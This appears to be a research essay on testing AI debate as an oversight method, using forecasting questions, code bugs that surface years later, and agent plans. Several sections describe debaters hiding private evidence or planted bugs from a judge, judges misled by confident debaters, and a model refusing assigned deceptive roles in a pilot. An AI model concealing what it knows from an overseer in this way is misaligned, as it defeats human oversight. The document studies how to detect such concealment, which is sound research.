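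The pages got past the filter in several ways. A missile database first published in 2017 had entries up to 2023. A 2016 article about North Korea contained no later information itself, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. One page gave its last update as 2020 but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by what it leaves out. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which revealed the answer to a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

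On 93 questions from 2025, a model that read only clean pages had a Brier score of 0.242, about the same as with no pages. With pages that strongly hinted at the answer or stated it, the score was 0.108. This 0.134 difference is far larger than any benefit a debate test is likely to find. If the debaters saw leaks of this strength on only 15% of the questions, and the judge in the comparison condition saw none, debate would falsely appear to improve the score by 0.02.

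Removing the bad pages doesn't remove all hints of later events, because today's search engine still ranks the old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently. Searching a fixed collection of documents saved at the time avoids most of this problem, particularly if the search only matches words.

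#### Through the choice of questions

Suppose that in 2025 a tester asks a model to forecast, as if it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If the model realises that the tester must already know the answer, it can deduce that the answer is no. If the question is instead of the form "Will this happen by 2036?", it can deduce that the answer is yes, because the only such questions resolved so far are those where the event happened. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of Halawi and colleagues' questions had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of the questions in another dataset were trivial for the same reason.

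Halawi and colleagues had avoided a related leak when they simulated forecasts on up to five dates per question. They spaced those dates using the planned closing date, because the actual resolution date would have given information away. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) likewise shows its model only the closing date originally posted. To fix the selection itself, Paleka and colleagues propose including a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

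Questions written from news reports after the event have their own giveaways. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that unless it had happened. In one dataset of this kind, even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of the answers right by exploiting such shortcuts. Any team can easily test for them before the debates start by running a weak classifier on the wording alone.

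#### Why leakage favours debate

Leakage can make debate look more helpful than it is when experimenters compare it with another condition. The debaters are usually stronger and newer than the judge, so they are more likely to know the outcome. A judge working alone gets none of that knowledge. In a debate, whoever argues for the true outcome can cite a detail that reveals it, or argue with more confidence. A consultant assigned the wrong answer has an incentive to leave that detail out.

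Everything the judge learns from the debaters is in the transcript, so a reviewer who knows the outcome can search it for facts that nobody could have known on the question's date. El Lahib and colleagues had an AI model rate web pages for leakage from 0 to 4. Its ratings exactly matched those of human raters 76% of the time, and it was better at spotting direct answers. The same scale would suit transcripts. Reviewing transcripts won't catch confidence that a debater doesn't explain, but experimenters can test for that by asking each debater privately for a probability before the debate and applying Zhang and Stadie's methods to those numbers.

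### What the debaters and the judge may read

If the debaters have documents that the judge lacks, a gain from debate may only show that they passed on useful facts, as in the story experiments. If everyone has the same documents, any gain has to come from the arguing. Both effects are worth measuring, but to tell them apart, the test needs a condition in which the judge reads all the documents and hears no debate.

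Anyone designing a debate test must decide separately how to handle market prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026. On market questions, ForecastBench shows each forecaster the current price. Among the forecasters with enough resolved questions to assess, 442 did worse than that price, and none beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. So a debater who finds and quotes the price may help the judge more than any argument could.

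The experimenters can show everyone the market price at the start, so that the judge's first probability already reflects it, and then see whether debate improves that probability. Paleka and colleagues favour this way of measuring a forecaster's edge over the crowd. But the test is hard to pass, because hardly anything predicts better than a busy market. Someone who wants to use debate on a company's internal projects, which have no prediction market, would learn more by removing prices from all the documents.

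### Assigned sides or stated probabilities

In the simplest format, one debater argues that the event will happen and the other that it won't. The experimenters can assign sides by coin toss, run each question again with the sides swapped, and compare the results directly with earlier debate experiments. But neither debater argues for an intermediate probability such as 70%, which may leave the judge overconfident.

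Alternatively, each debater states a probability and defends it. They then argue over whether, say, 70% is too high, which is what someone using a forecast usually wants to know. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (Irwin, Rago and Toni, 2022) describes a similar format for human or artificial forecasters. One participant proposes a forecast, others argue for raising or lowering it, and participants give further arguments for and against those changes. The method also flags participants whose forecasts don't fit the arguments they have accepted. Stating probabilities can weaken the test of debate, because if both debaters say about 70%, they have little to argue about and the judge can copy the number.

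Assigning sides is probably the better starting point, because it guarantees a disagreement on every question. A second round with stated probabilities could show whether assigning sides caused any overconfidence.

### The judge's two probabilities

The judge should give a probability before the debate and another afterwards. The change shows how the debate affected each forecast. An average score can hide this, because if debate improves half the forecasts and worsens the other half, it may appear to have no effect. Human judges may stick to their first number, so some should give only the second. With an AI judge, the experimenters can use a fresh copy for each forecast.

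A single probability from the judge is all the scorer needs on a forecasting question, because the event either happens or doesn't. A separate label for each debater would be less useful. In some of Elasky and colleagues' coding debates, the judge marked each debater correct or incorrect, with a confidence of at least 50%, and could mark both correct, which makes sense when two programs might both work.

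The experimenters should date the probabilities and transcripts and store them where the team can't change them. For past questions, someone outside the team can keep the outcomes sealed until these records are stored. Otherwise it is too easy for the experimenters to see a bad result and then decide that some of the questions were ambiguous.

### Scoring when luck plays a part

Accuracy can't distinguish a judge who says 51% from one who says 99%, but the Brier score can. Take an event with a 70% chance of happening, where even a perfect judge can expect only 70% accuracy. A judge who reports a probability *r* has an expected Brier score of 0.7(1 − *r*)² + 0.3*r*², which works out as follows:

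| Probability reported | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 |

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 90% does as badly as a forecast of 50%, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. Even the best forecast, 70%, has an expected score of 0.21, so a Brier score means little without another score on the same questions to compare it with.

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, is useful to check but bad to optimise for. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which one will be chosen. One who gives 10% to five favourites, including the winner, and 0.5% to everyone else is worse calibrated but far more useful. The second forecaster rightly gets the better Brier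 score, 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better).

Those numbers also show that rare events have little effect on a Brier score. In a mixed set, improvement on questions with probabilities near 50% will outweigh any effect debate has on forecasts of unlikely disasters. Experimenters who care about disasters should report scores for those questions separately and add the logarithmic score, which penalizes a confident miss much more heavily than the Brier score does.

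#### How many questions

Experimenters can compare debate with another condition by running the same questions under both and taking the difference in Brier score on each question. These differences vary a lot because of luck. Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening, and one judge always says 70% while another always says 50%. The first judge's score is better by 0.16 when the event happens and worse by 0.24 when it doesn't. The first judge therefore does worse on three questions in ten on average, and its average advantage is only 0.04.

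The test needs (2.8*s*/*d*)² questions, where *d* is the smallest average improvement it should detect and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences, a measure of how much they vary. The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size, with a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. With a standard deviation of 0.25, detecting an improvement of 0.02 takes 35², or 1,225, questions, and detecting an improvement of 0.01 takes 4,900. With 104 yes-or-no questions, the number of World Cup matches, the test could reliably detect only improvements of about 0.07 or more.

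These figures assume that the questions are independent, which they seldom are. For example, fifty questions about American policy in 2025 all depended partly on who won the 2024 election. If debate happened to push judges towards predicting the right winner, they would do well on most of the fifty, but their results would give the experimenters only about as much evidence as a single question.

Under a standard formula, *N* questions whose score differences have a pairwise correlation of ρ count as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent questions. If the 1,225 questions fall into 49 topics of 25 questions each, with a correlation of 0.1 within each topic and none between topics, every 25 count as about 7.4 and the whole set as about 360. If every pair of questions had a correlation of just 0.01, the set would count as about 93, and adding more questions could never bring it above 100.

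*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to AI agents. Ten copies of one model made such similar mistakes that they counted as about 1.4 independent forecasters. A panel of ten identical AI judges therefore adds little to a single judge, and even ten very different judges can't reduce how much the event itself depends on luck.

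Paleka and colleagues recommend testing in several separate periods, with a new starting date for each, so that one election can't dominate them all. Rankings from a single period can be fragile. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary table in March 2026, but only one did by April, as more questions resolved.

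#### The agent score difference

A judge can be accurate without providing any oversight. If a judge believes whatever an AI says and the AI is usually honest, the judge will usually be right, but the AI could lie without penalty. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) uses this example to argue for replacing judge accuracy with the agent score difference, which is the extra score an AI earns from the judge by arguing for the true answer rather than the false one.

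The experimenters run each question twice, once with the AI arguing for each answer. Let *p* be the judge's probability for the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and *q* the judge's probability for the false answer after the AI has argued for that. The agent score difference is log *p* − log *q*. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.6, the difference is about 0.29, so the AI scores higher when it argues for the true answer. For the judge who believes everything, *p* and *q* are both 1 and the difference is zero.

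This measure works for consultancy and other protocols as well as for debate. Because experimenters assign the sides, they can use it on questions nobody can answer yet. They run the protocol with both assignments of sides and find out later which AI was arguing for the truth.

For forecasts, though, the truth means what eventually happened, so an AI that argued for an unlikely outcome gets credit if it happens. The agent score difference also rewards overconfidence. When two identical debaters speak at the same time, both runs produce the same debate, so *q* is 1 − *p*. In that case, on events with a 70% chance, a judge who always says 70% produces an average difference of 0.34, and one who always says 90% produces 0.88. The version based on Brier scores has the same fault. The agent score difference can help to show whether a protocol rewards arguing for what turns out to be true, but the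 ordinary Brier score should be used to decide which judge forecasts better.

### What researchers have tried so far

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have had two AI debaters argue opposite sides of a forecasting question before a judge, then scored the judge's probability against the outcome. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) cites a related 2026 paper by Gorur, Rago and Toni on argumentation among several models for forecasting. Some forecasting companies also have models from different developers debate the answer, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

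The most informative results come from cooperative discussion. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called InfoDelphi on 375 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, with up to 30 documents for each. The researchers gave three copies of a model the most relevant half of the documents and divided the rest among them, so that each copy had some the others lacked. Each copy gave a probability with reasons, read what the others had written and gave a final probability. A formula combined the three final probabilities, with more weight on the more extreme ones.

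| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| InfoDelphi | 0.178 |
| InfoDelphi, all documents shared | 0.193 |
| InfoDelphi, exchanging probabilities without reasons | 0.211 |
| Discussion among models with the same documents | 0.202 |
| One model, simple instructions | 0.201 |

Li and colleagues report improvements of 12% to 18% over the strongest alternatives and conclude that discussion helps mainly when the participants know different things. That is plausible and agrees with theoretical work they cite, in which discussion among models with identical information isn't expected to improve accuracy. But the size of the effect is uncertain. When they repeated the experiment three times, the main model's average score was 0.189, much closer to the alternatives' scores. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a test of 375 questions can reliably detect only differences of about 0.036 or more. The documents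 could also date from any time before the market resolved, so some questions may have been nearly settled by the time the documents were written.

None of this was judged debate, because the three copies had the same goal of answering correctly, none had to defend a side, and a formula replaced the judge. In a judged debate, a debater would share a private document only if it helped its own case.

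### Forecasters that may be better than the judge

AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on extrapolation. The institute had acknowledged this and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

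The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest, doesn't have that problem, because people and AI systems forecast the same questions over the same months. In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written shortly before the result, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, and one season leaves room for luck. By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* treated the matter as settled for traditional questions and moved on to conditional ones, such as how likely a crash would be if a particular party won. Experts told its author that AI was probably still behind the top human forecasters on conditional questions.

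This means that an ordinary human judge in a debate test will often be a worse forecaster than the debaters, which is the situation debate is meant for. But instead of listening to two copies of a model argue, the judge could ask one copy for its probability. If judges score 0.17 after a debate and the model alone scores a better 0.15, the debate wasn't useful as advice. It might still be useful as supervision, since the judge can't always assume that the probability a model reports is its best estimate.

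### When a debater knows more than it says

Forecasting questions are a good test of whether a judge can reach a sensible probability after hearing two debaters. They are weakest as a test of whether the judge can cope with a debater who hides what it knows, because the debaters seldom know what will happen and so have little to hide. A safety team worries about a model that argues for a plan it knows will fail. A judge could do very well on questions about elections and interest rates without ever having faced such a model.

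Experimenters can create something closer by giving one debater private evidence. Suppose the question is whether a factory will open by June. A well-informed judge would put the chance at 60% based on the public documents, but an unpublished inspection report would lower that estimate to 30%. The experimenters give the report to the debater who must argue that the factory will open by June, and they don't tell the judge or the opponent what is in it.

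If the judge still says 60% after the debate, the debater has kept its secret. The opponent can't quote the report, but it can ask whether an inspection has taken place and point out an evasive answer. In another version, both debaters have the report but the judge doesn't. This version should be much easier because the opponent can reveal the report, so a protocol that fails here is unlikely to work on the harder version.

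Private evidence also makes the test easier to run. The experimenters can show all the documents to a separate group of judges and compare their probability with the debate judge's without waiting for June. If the right probability is 30%, an answer of 60% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.09. Once the outcomes arrive, the experimenters need only about 75 independent questions to detect a difference of that size.

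Suitable evidence is hard to find. Organisations have internal reports on projects whose outcomes will become public, but may not want to share them. For past questions, experimenters can withhold a decisive document from the time, or even tell one debater the outcome. Deliberately leaking the outcome is useful for studying concealment, but the results should not be counted as forecasts.

Even then, the debater hides something because the experimenters gave it a document and told it to win. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues make a similar point about their benchmark, which assumes that models told to mislead behave reasonably like models that would mislead without being told to. Knowledge a model picked up in training may also be harder to expose than the contents of a document, because the opponent has no document to ask about.

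## Testing debate on code whose bugs surface later

Code suits delayed-resolution tests well because a bug can go unnoticed for decades even as developers read and test the program. When both debaters can read the same code, neither can hide a bug from the other the way it could withhold a private inspection report. Software projects also keep dated records of when a bug was introduced and when it was found.

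### What a clean test run proves

Suppose a program crashes once in every million runs, when two operations finish in the wrong order. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one crash in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*n*.

| Test runs | Chance of at least one crash |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

A developer who sees 1,000 clean runs has learned almost nothing about this defect. It takes about three million clean runs to rule out a crash rate of one in a million with 95% confidence. A defect half as frequent would still cause no crash in three million runs 22% of the time.

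How long a judge's mistake takes to show also depends on the crash rate and on how often people run the program. Suppose a program crashes once in a million runs on average. If people run it 1,000 times a day, the first crash comes after almost three years on average. If they run it a billion times a day, it crashes about 1,000 times on the first day. A year without a bug report is therefore much better evidence that a program is correct if the program is widely used.

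All of this assumes that the tests resemble the conditions the program will meet. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that appears only when a single video frame contains 65,536 slices. Ordinary video has a handful per frame, so random test files had never triggered the flaw, but an attacker can build the necessary frame. Claiming that a program crashes less than once in a million ordinary runs is therefore different from claiming that no input can crash it, and the experimenters should tell the debaters which claim they are arguing about.

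### How long bugs last

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has unusually good records of where its bugs came from. Developers who fix a bug in it often add a "Fixes" tag naming the commit (recorded change) that introduced the bug. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) used these tags to date 125,183 bugs. They lasted 2.1 years on average, with a median of 0.7 years, and 13.5% lasted at least five years. Race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of operations, lasted 5.1 years on average. One memory leak lasted 19 years, probably because nobody had run a particular script in a loop for 20 minutes.

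The average could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, which makes it too short. Qu also reports that developers found none of the 2010 bugs within a year, compared with 69% of the 2022 bugs, and credits better tools for the increase. But zero is hard to believe, and developers probably rarely used the tags in 2010, so quick fixes left no record. That would make the average too long.

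The date a flaw entered the code is uncertain too. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) traced the lines changed by Android security fixes back to the commits that had added them. The average flaw lasted 883 or 1,350 days, depending on which commit counts as the origin. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) estimates that flaws in open-source packages last about four years, but warns that this is probably too long because its method counts every version that might be affected.

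In 2026 AI systems began finding many of the older bugs. ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw* reports a ten-year-old flaw in the web server NGINX. It also describes 59 Linux kernel bugs that Microsoft researchers found with an AI tool. The average age of these bugs was over eight years, far above Qu's average. This is expected, because a new search of old code can find only bugs that earlier searches missed.

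People had known about some of these weaknesses without being able to prove them dangerous. Infobae's *Una inteligencia artificial encontró en dos días cómo explotar una falla* (2026) reports that a security researcher warned in 2004 about a weakness in PHP, a language used by most websites. An attack required making a server run out of memory at a precise point, which took more trial and error than anyone had managed. An AI system found a working method in two days. A debater arguing about PHP in 2005 could have described the danger correctly without having a working attack to show the judge.

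### Programs that passed their tests and were wrong

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, tests whether AI systems can repair 500 reported problems in real software projects. It accepts a patch, or proposed change, that passes the test files developers changed for the original repair. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran each project's other tests, and 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. They then had a model write tests to distinguish each patch from the developers' repair, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. Different behaviour can be harmless, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand and found 28.6% definitely wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches were incorrect. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites an audit of 30 leading systems in which about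 one in five accepted patches were incorrect.

Tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Human reviewers judged that tests checking too little were the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while an AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%.

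Human approval cannot replace better tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing. The adjustment was large because the same maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written patches that their projects had already adopted. Some of their objections concerned style, so a rejected patch may still work. The AI systems date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

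Faulty labels can easily hide the effect of debate. Elasky and Nakasako found broken tests in 171 of the 1,140 tasks in another coding benchmark and ambiguous instructions in 208. After they repaired the benchmark, judges' measured accuracy rose by 20 to 25 percentage points, more than debate has added in any coding experiment so far.

### Three ways to build the test

Experimenters can use a real bug that developers found years later, plant a bug themselves, or hold back the tests that would reveal one.

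| Design | Who knows of the flaw before the verdict | Source of the label | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewound repository | The experimenters | A later fix | Rebuilding old software and checking for leakage |
| Planted defect | The experimenters and one debater | The experimenters' own records | Skilled engineers' time |
| Withheld tests | Ideally nobody | Stronger tests, run after the verdict | Writing and checking the tests |

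#### Rewinding a project

The experimenters search a project's repository, its store of code and past changes, for a commit that later turned out to contain a bug. They restore the project to the day of that commit and remove everything written afterwards. They pair the commit with another of similar size and date, from the same part of the project, that has no recorded bug. Two debaters then argue over whether each commit introduced a bug, and the judge gives a probability that it did.

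Qu collected two decades of labels in just six hours. The project adopted every commit, including those the judge rejects, so the experimenters can score the judge's rejections as well as its approvals.

Leakage is harder to control, because models have memorized many obscure bugs as well as famous ones. OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only the identification number of a benchmark task, and the model reproduced details of the problem and the exact repair. Every leading model OpenAI tested had memorized at least some tasks. A model may also have memorized details of later versions of the software. While working on old code, GPT-5.2 reproduced information from release notes that a later version had added a particular option. A debater with such memory could find a bug by noticing which line is missing, without understanding why the line matters.

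The best protection against models already knowing about a bug is to use old bugs that developers fixed after the models' training ended. The models may have seen the faulty code in training, but nobody had yet written about the fault. In Qu's sample of 9,876 kernel bugs fixed in 2025, 19.4% had lasted at least five years, which gives about 1,900 cases from one year of one project. Bugs that AI tools discovered in 2026 are by definition bugs that AI can find, so a test that uses only these will make AI debaters look better than they are.

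The historical record of bugs is also incomplete. *From Y2K to Patch Tuesday 2025* describes an audit of the Windows 2000 source code that produced 11 findings with strong evidence. Four matched bugs that Microsoft fixed 6 to 25 years after release. The other seven had no direct match, so they may be mistakes or real bugs that nobody else reported. If experimenters treated every unmatched finding as false, they would penalise any debater who was the first to find a real bug. They should investigate these findings or leave them out of the score.

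#### Planting a defect

In this test, an engineer adds a bug to working code and tells only the debater who must defend the code. This is like giving one debater a private document. The experimenters know the answer immediately. If they write the program themselves and keep it private, no model can have memorized it.

Microsoft ran such a search without a debate. Its *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that a system of more than 100 AI agents found all 21 bugs that engineers had planted in a private driver, a program that controls a device, and raised no false alarms. The system also found 96% of the real bugs from the previous five years in one Windows component and 100% in another. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, there were 28 such bugs in the first component and 7 in the second. A system that finds only 65% of such bugs would still find all seven about one time in twenty. The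 planted test is cleaner, but it doesn't show how the system performs on ordinary code. iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* notes that Microsoft did not publish a false-alarm rate for its searches for real bugs.

Planted bugs may also be easier to find than natural ones, because an engineer who has to plant many bugs quickly is unlikely to invent one like the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug. That bug combined two mistakes. The first was that the code didn't check the start of a range of data, which was usually harmless. The second could cause a crash, but only if one number was both lower than a second number and higher than a third, which looked impossible. Because the start of the range was unchecked, an attacker could set it to an extreme value that made the computer's arithmetic wrap around, so that both comparisons came out true.

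A compromise is to take a real bug and rebuild it in unfamiliar private code. One missing comparison caused the 19-year-old memory leak, so an engineer could write a new program with the same structure and leave out the same comparison. The experimenters should also check every bug the opponent reports, because the program may contain defects that nobody planted.

#### Withholding the better tests

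In this design, an AI writes a program and everyone sees it pass a basic set of tests. The debaters argue over whether the program is correct, and the judge gives a probability that it is. After the judge answers, the experimenters run a more thorough set of tests. Nobody, including the AI that wrote the program, needs to know of any flaw in advance, so this design is better suited than planted bugs to studying a model's unintentional mistakes.

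Experimenters could use existing tests from real projects, showing the ones that developers wrote for one repair and withholding the rest. In Wang and colleagues' study, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed those remaining tests. Experimenters could also add tests written by a model, as Wang and colleagues did, and have engineers check any disagreement. OpenAI used five engineers for each of its suspect benchmark tasks. The experiment needs many programs because most will be sound. If 11% of the programs that pass the basic tests are wrong, it takes about 900 such programs to get 100 wrong ones.

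The delay is artificial, because the experimenters could have run the better tests at the start. These tests catch only bugs that today's testers know how to catch, so good results are weak evidence of how debate would do on bugs that would take 19 years to surface. The design is still a sensible place to start, because the experimenters get results the same day.

### Code with no known bug

In any of these designs, the label "no bug found so far" is provisional. It is particularly doubtful for the kernel, where only about 28% of the commits that mention a fix carry a proper tag. A commit that looks clean in the tag records may have contained a bug that was fixed years ago by an untagged commit.

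The longer a commit goes without a reported bug, the less likely it is to contain one. Suppose one commit in five contains a bug, and bugs last as long as those in Qu's data, where 43% survived the first year and 13.5% survived five. A commit with no reported bug after one year then has about a 10% chance of containing one, since 0.2 × 0.43 / (0.2 × 0.43 + 0.8) is 0.097. After five years, the chance is about 3%. The true chances are higher because Qu's data includes only bugs that somebody eventually found. Experimenters could use as clean examples only commits that have gone at least five years without a reported bug, and report how the results change if 3% or 10% of the clean labels are wrong.

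For younger commits, researchers can use survival analysis, which estimates how long something lasts when some cases are still unfinished. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) lists several studies that apply it to software flaws. Suppose a judge approved 100 commits, and developers found bugs in 10 of them during the first year. Another 30 are only a year old, so they drop out of the calculation after the first year. During the second year, developers found bugs in 6 of the remaining 60. The chance of lasting two years without a reported bug is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Counting 84 clean commits out of 100 would overstate it, because 30 of them haven't been through a second year.

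The experimenters can draw the same curve for commits the judge rejected. If the verdicts are informative, developers should find bugs in the rejected commits sooner. The two groups should come from similar parts of the project, because in Qu's data bugs lasted 4.2 years on average in a set of rarely tested drivers and 1.1 years in a heavily tested component. Experimenters also can't assume that the worst bugs surface first. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) cites an Android study in which more severe flaws lasted longer, but its own results did not agree.

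How hard people look for bugs also affects when bugs surface. ITPro reports that the latest version of the database PostgreSQL came out three weeks late after the number of bug fixes rose by 86%. A commit that survives 2026 without a bug report has probably been examined more closely than one that survived 2010, so old survival curves are a poor guide to new code.

One remedy is to end the test by searching every program for bugs in the same way, whether or not the judge approved it. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20,000 on a thousand searches of OpenBSD. The search that found the 27-year-old bug cost under $50, but they couldn't have known in advance which search would find it. Searching 50 programs on that scale could cost up to $1 million, though small programs should need much less. The searching model should be different from the debaters, or at least much more thorough, because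 a program would count as clean if they all missed its bug.

### What the judge may run

The rules for the judge can affect the result as much as the choice of bugs. A judge who can read the code but not run it has to imagine what it does. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, gives reading code without running it as an example of work that people may have to supervise without being able to assess, since they can't tell from reading whether or how the code will run.

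Suppose the judge may also see the result of running the program on an input that a debater proposes. Wang and colleagues describe a geometry program that wrongly reported imaginary coordinates whenever a certain setting was off. The AI's patch skipped the check when the setting was off. The judge can't confirm a debater's prediction that this will cause trouble one day, but the debater could propose a point with a truly imaginary coordinate, turn the setting off and run the program. The patched program accepts the point. The judge can now check in a second a claim that might have taken a user years to prove, as long as the judge knows that the program should have rejected the point.

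For some bugs, even that last step is automatic. Tools can detect when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and Carlini and colleagues report that an earlier model submitted 112 Firefox bugs with this kind of evidence and that all of them were real. Once a debater has an input that triggers such an error, the judge has nothing left to decide. Experimenters should therefore report these debates separately from those in which nobody produced a failing input, because only the latter test how the judge handles a late claim.

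In those remaining debates, the judge has to decide how strongly the opponent's failure to find a bug suggests that the program is correct. Suppose one program in five has a bug. If the opponent finds a failing input for 70% of faulty programs, a program that survives has about a 7% chance of being faulty. If the opponent finds one for only 10%, the chance is still about 18%. The judge can't tell from one debate which kind of opponent it has, but the experimenters can measure the opponent's success rate on planted bugs and tell the judge.

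A judge should not insist on an input that makes the code fail. In 2024 a kernel developer noticed that some code didn't check the length of certain fields. He wrote that he hadn't managed to make it crash, but fixed it anyway because the behaviour was unsafe. A year later, a security researcher found a way round his fix. A judge who required a crash would have ignored both the 2024 warning and the 2004 warning about PHP.

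A judge who can run anything can find bugs by testing, so debate may add less. Judges in the comparison conditions must have the same tools and time as the debate judges. Otherwise, researchers may credit debate with bugs that the judge would have found alone.

### When the judge can't program

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which New York University researchers compared debate with assigned consultancy. The five judges had no programming experience and almost no way to check code, though they could search the web. Each question showed a short function, an input and two possible outputs.

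| Pilot | Model | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier functions | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Harder functions | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Ten verdicts per condition are too few to show which is better. The researchers dropped the project because the models argued so badly for wrong answers. One consultant claimed that the text "Hello world" satisfied a condition in an abstract, metaphorical sense. Claude 3 Opus refused to take part when its instructions contained any hint of misleading someone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched sides. On harder questions, even debaters with the right answer made many mistakes. The researchers don't count the pilots as evidence against debate, because consultants assigned the wrong answer rarely fooled the judges, which left little for debate to correct.

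Anyone could have settled these questions immediately by running the function, so the pilots tested a gap in expertise, not a delay. But a planted-defect test could fail for the same reason, because it needs a debater who can hide a known bug well. Today's models are far more capable, but they may refuse or give themselves away. The experimenters can check this by first running consultancy with a consultant who knows about the bug. If judges reject nearly all the faulty programs, the test is too easy to show whether an opponent helps.

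The judges averaged only one or two searches per debate, and some typed in only a variable name. They mostly looked for contradictions instead. One judge believed a consultant largely because it gave the same evidence however the judge phrased the question. Consistency is weak evidence about a latent bug, because a debater who mistakenly believes the code is sound will be just as consistent as one who is right.

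Judges who can read the code may also accept faulty programs too readily. In experiments that Elasky and Nakasako published in February 2026, two AI models each wrote a program and a weaker model judged whether each was correct. When both programs were wrong, the judge for one pair of models was right 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy. It seems to have judged as if at least one of two confident debaters must have a working program. Two rival programs can easily share a bug that surfaces later, so it is safer to debate a single program. Elasky and colleagues later found a benefit in that format, and nearly all of it came from the critic's first message. A test in this format could therefore skip the rebuttals and spend the money on more programs.

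Letting a judge run a few checks may not help. If the judge can test the code on three inputs, the debater defending it can suggest three that the code handles correctly, and the judge may take the results as proof that the debater is reliable. The opponent should therefore choose at least some of the inputs. Experimenters can also vary the number of checks, for example from zero to twenty, to find out whether a small number makes judges more confident but no more accurate.

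## Testing debate on plans and long agent runs

Experimenters can search a program for bugs whether or not the judge approved it. A plan is harder to score, because carrying it out usually means giving up the alternative. But if the plan is for a game, a simulation or a task on a computer, experimenters can save the state before the decision, try one plan, then restore it and try the other.

### Stopping a run and continuing it

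Suppose an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps by running commands and reading the results, is moving a shop's order records to a new database. At step 60 its conversion script fails for the third time. Plan A is to repair the script, and plan B is to start again with a different tool. The test could go as follows:

1. Choose the stopping step without looking at how the original run ended.
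2. Save everything that affects what happens next, including files, running programs and the agent's own record of the task.
3. Give the debaters and the judge the record up to that step, and have one debater argue for each plan.
4. Record the judge's probability that each plan will succeed.
5. Restore the saved state and run many rollouts under each plan, with the same agent carrying out both.
6. Compare the judge's probabilities with the share of rollouts that succeeded.

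If plan A succeeds in 60 of 100 rollouts, a judge who gave it 90% was clearly overconfident. A single real outcome could never show this. The same method can test whether a judge can tell if a run is on course. The debaters argue over whether the agent will finish the task without interference, and the experimenters then let the run continue unchanged. They use the simulated outcomes only to score the judge, unlike in Liang and colleagues' training method.

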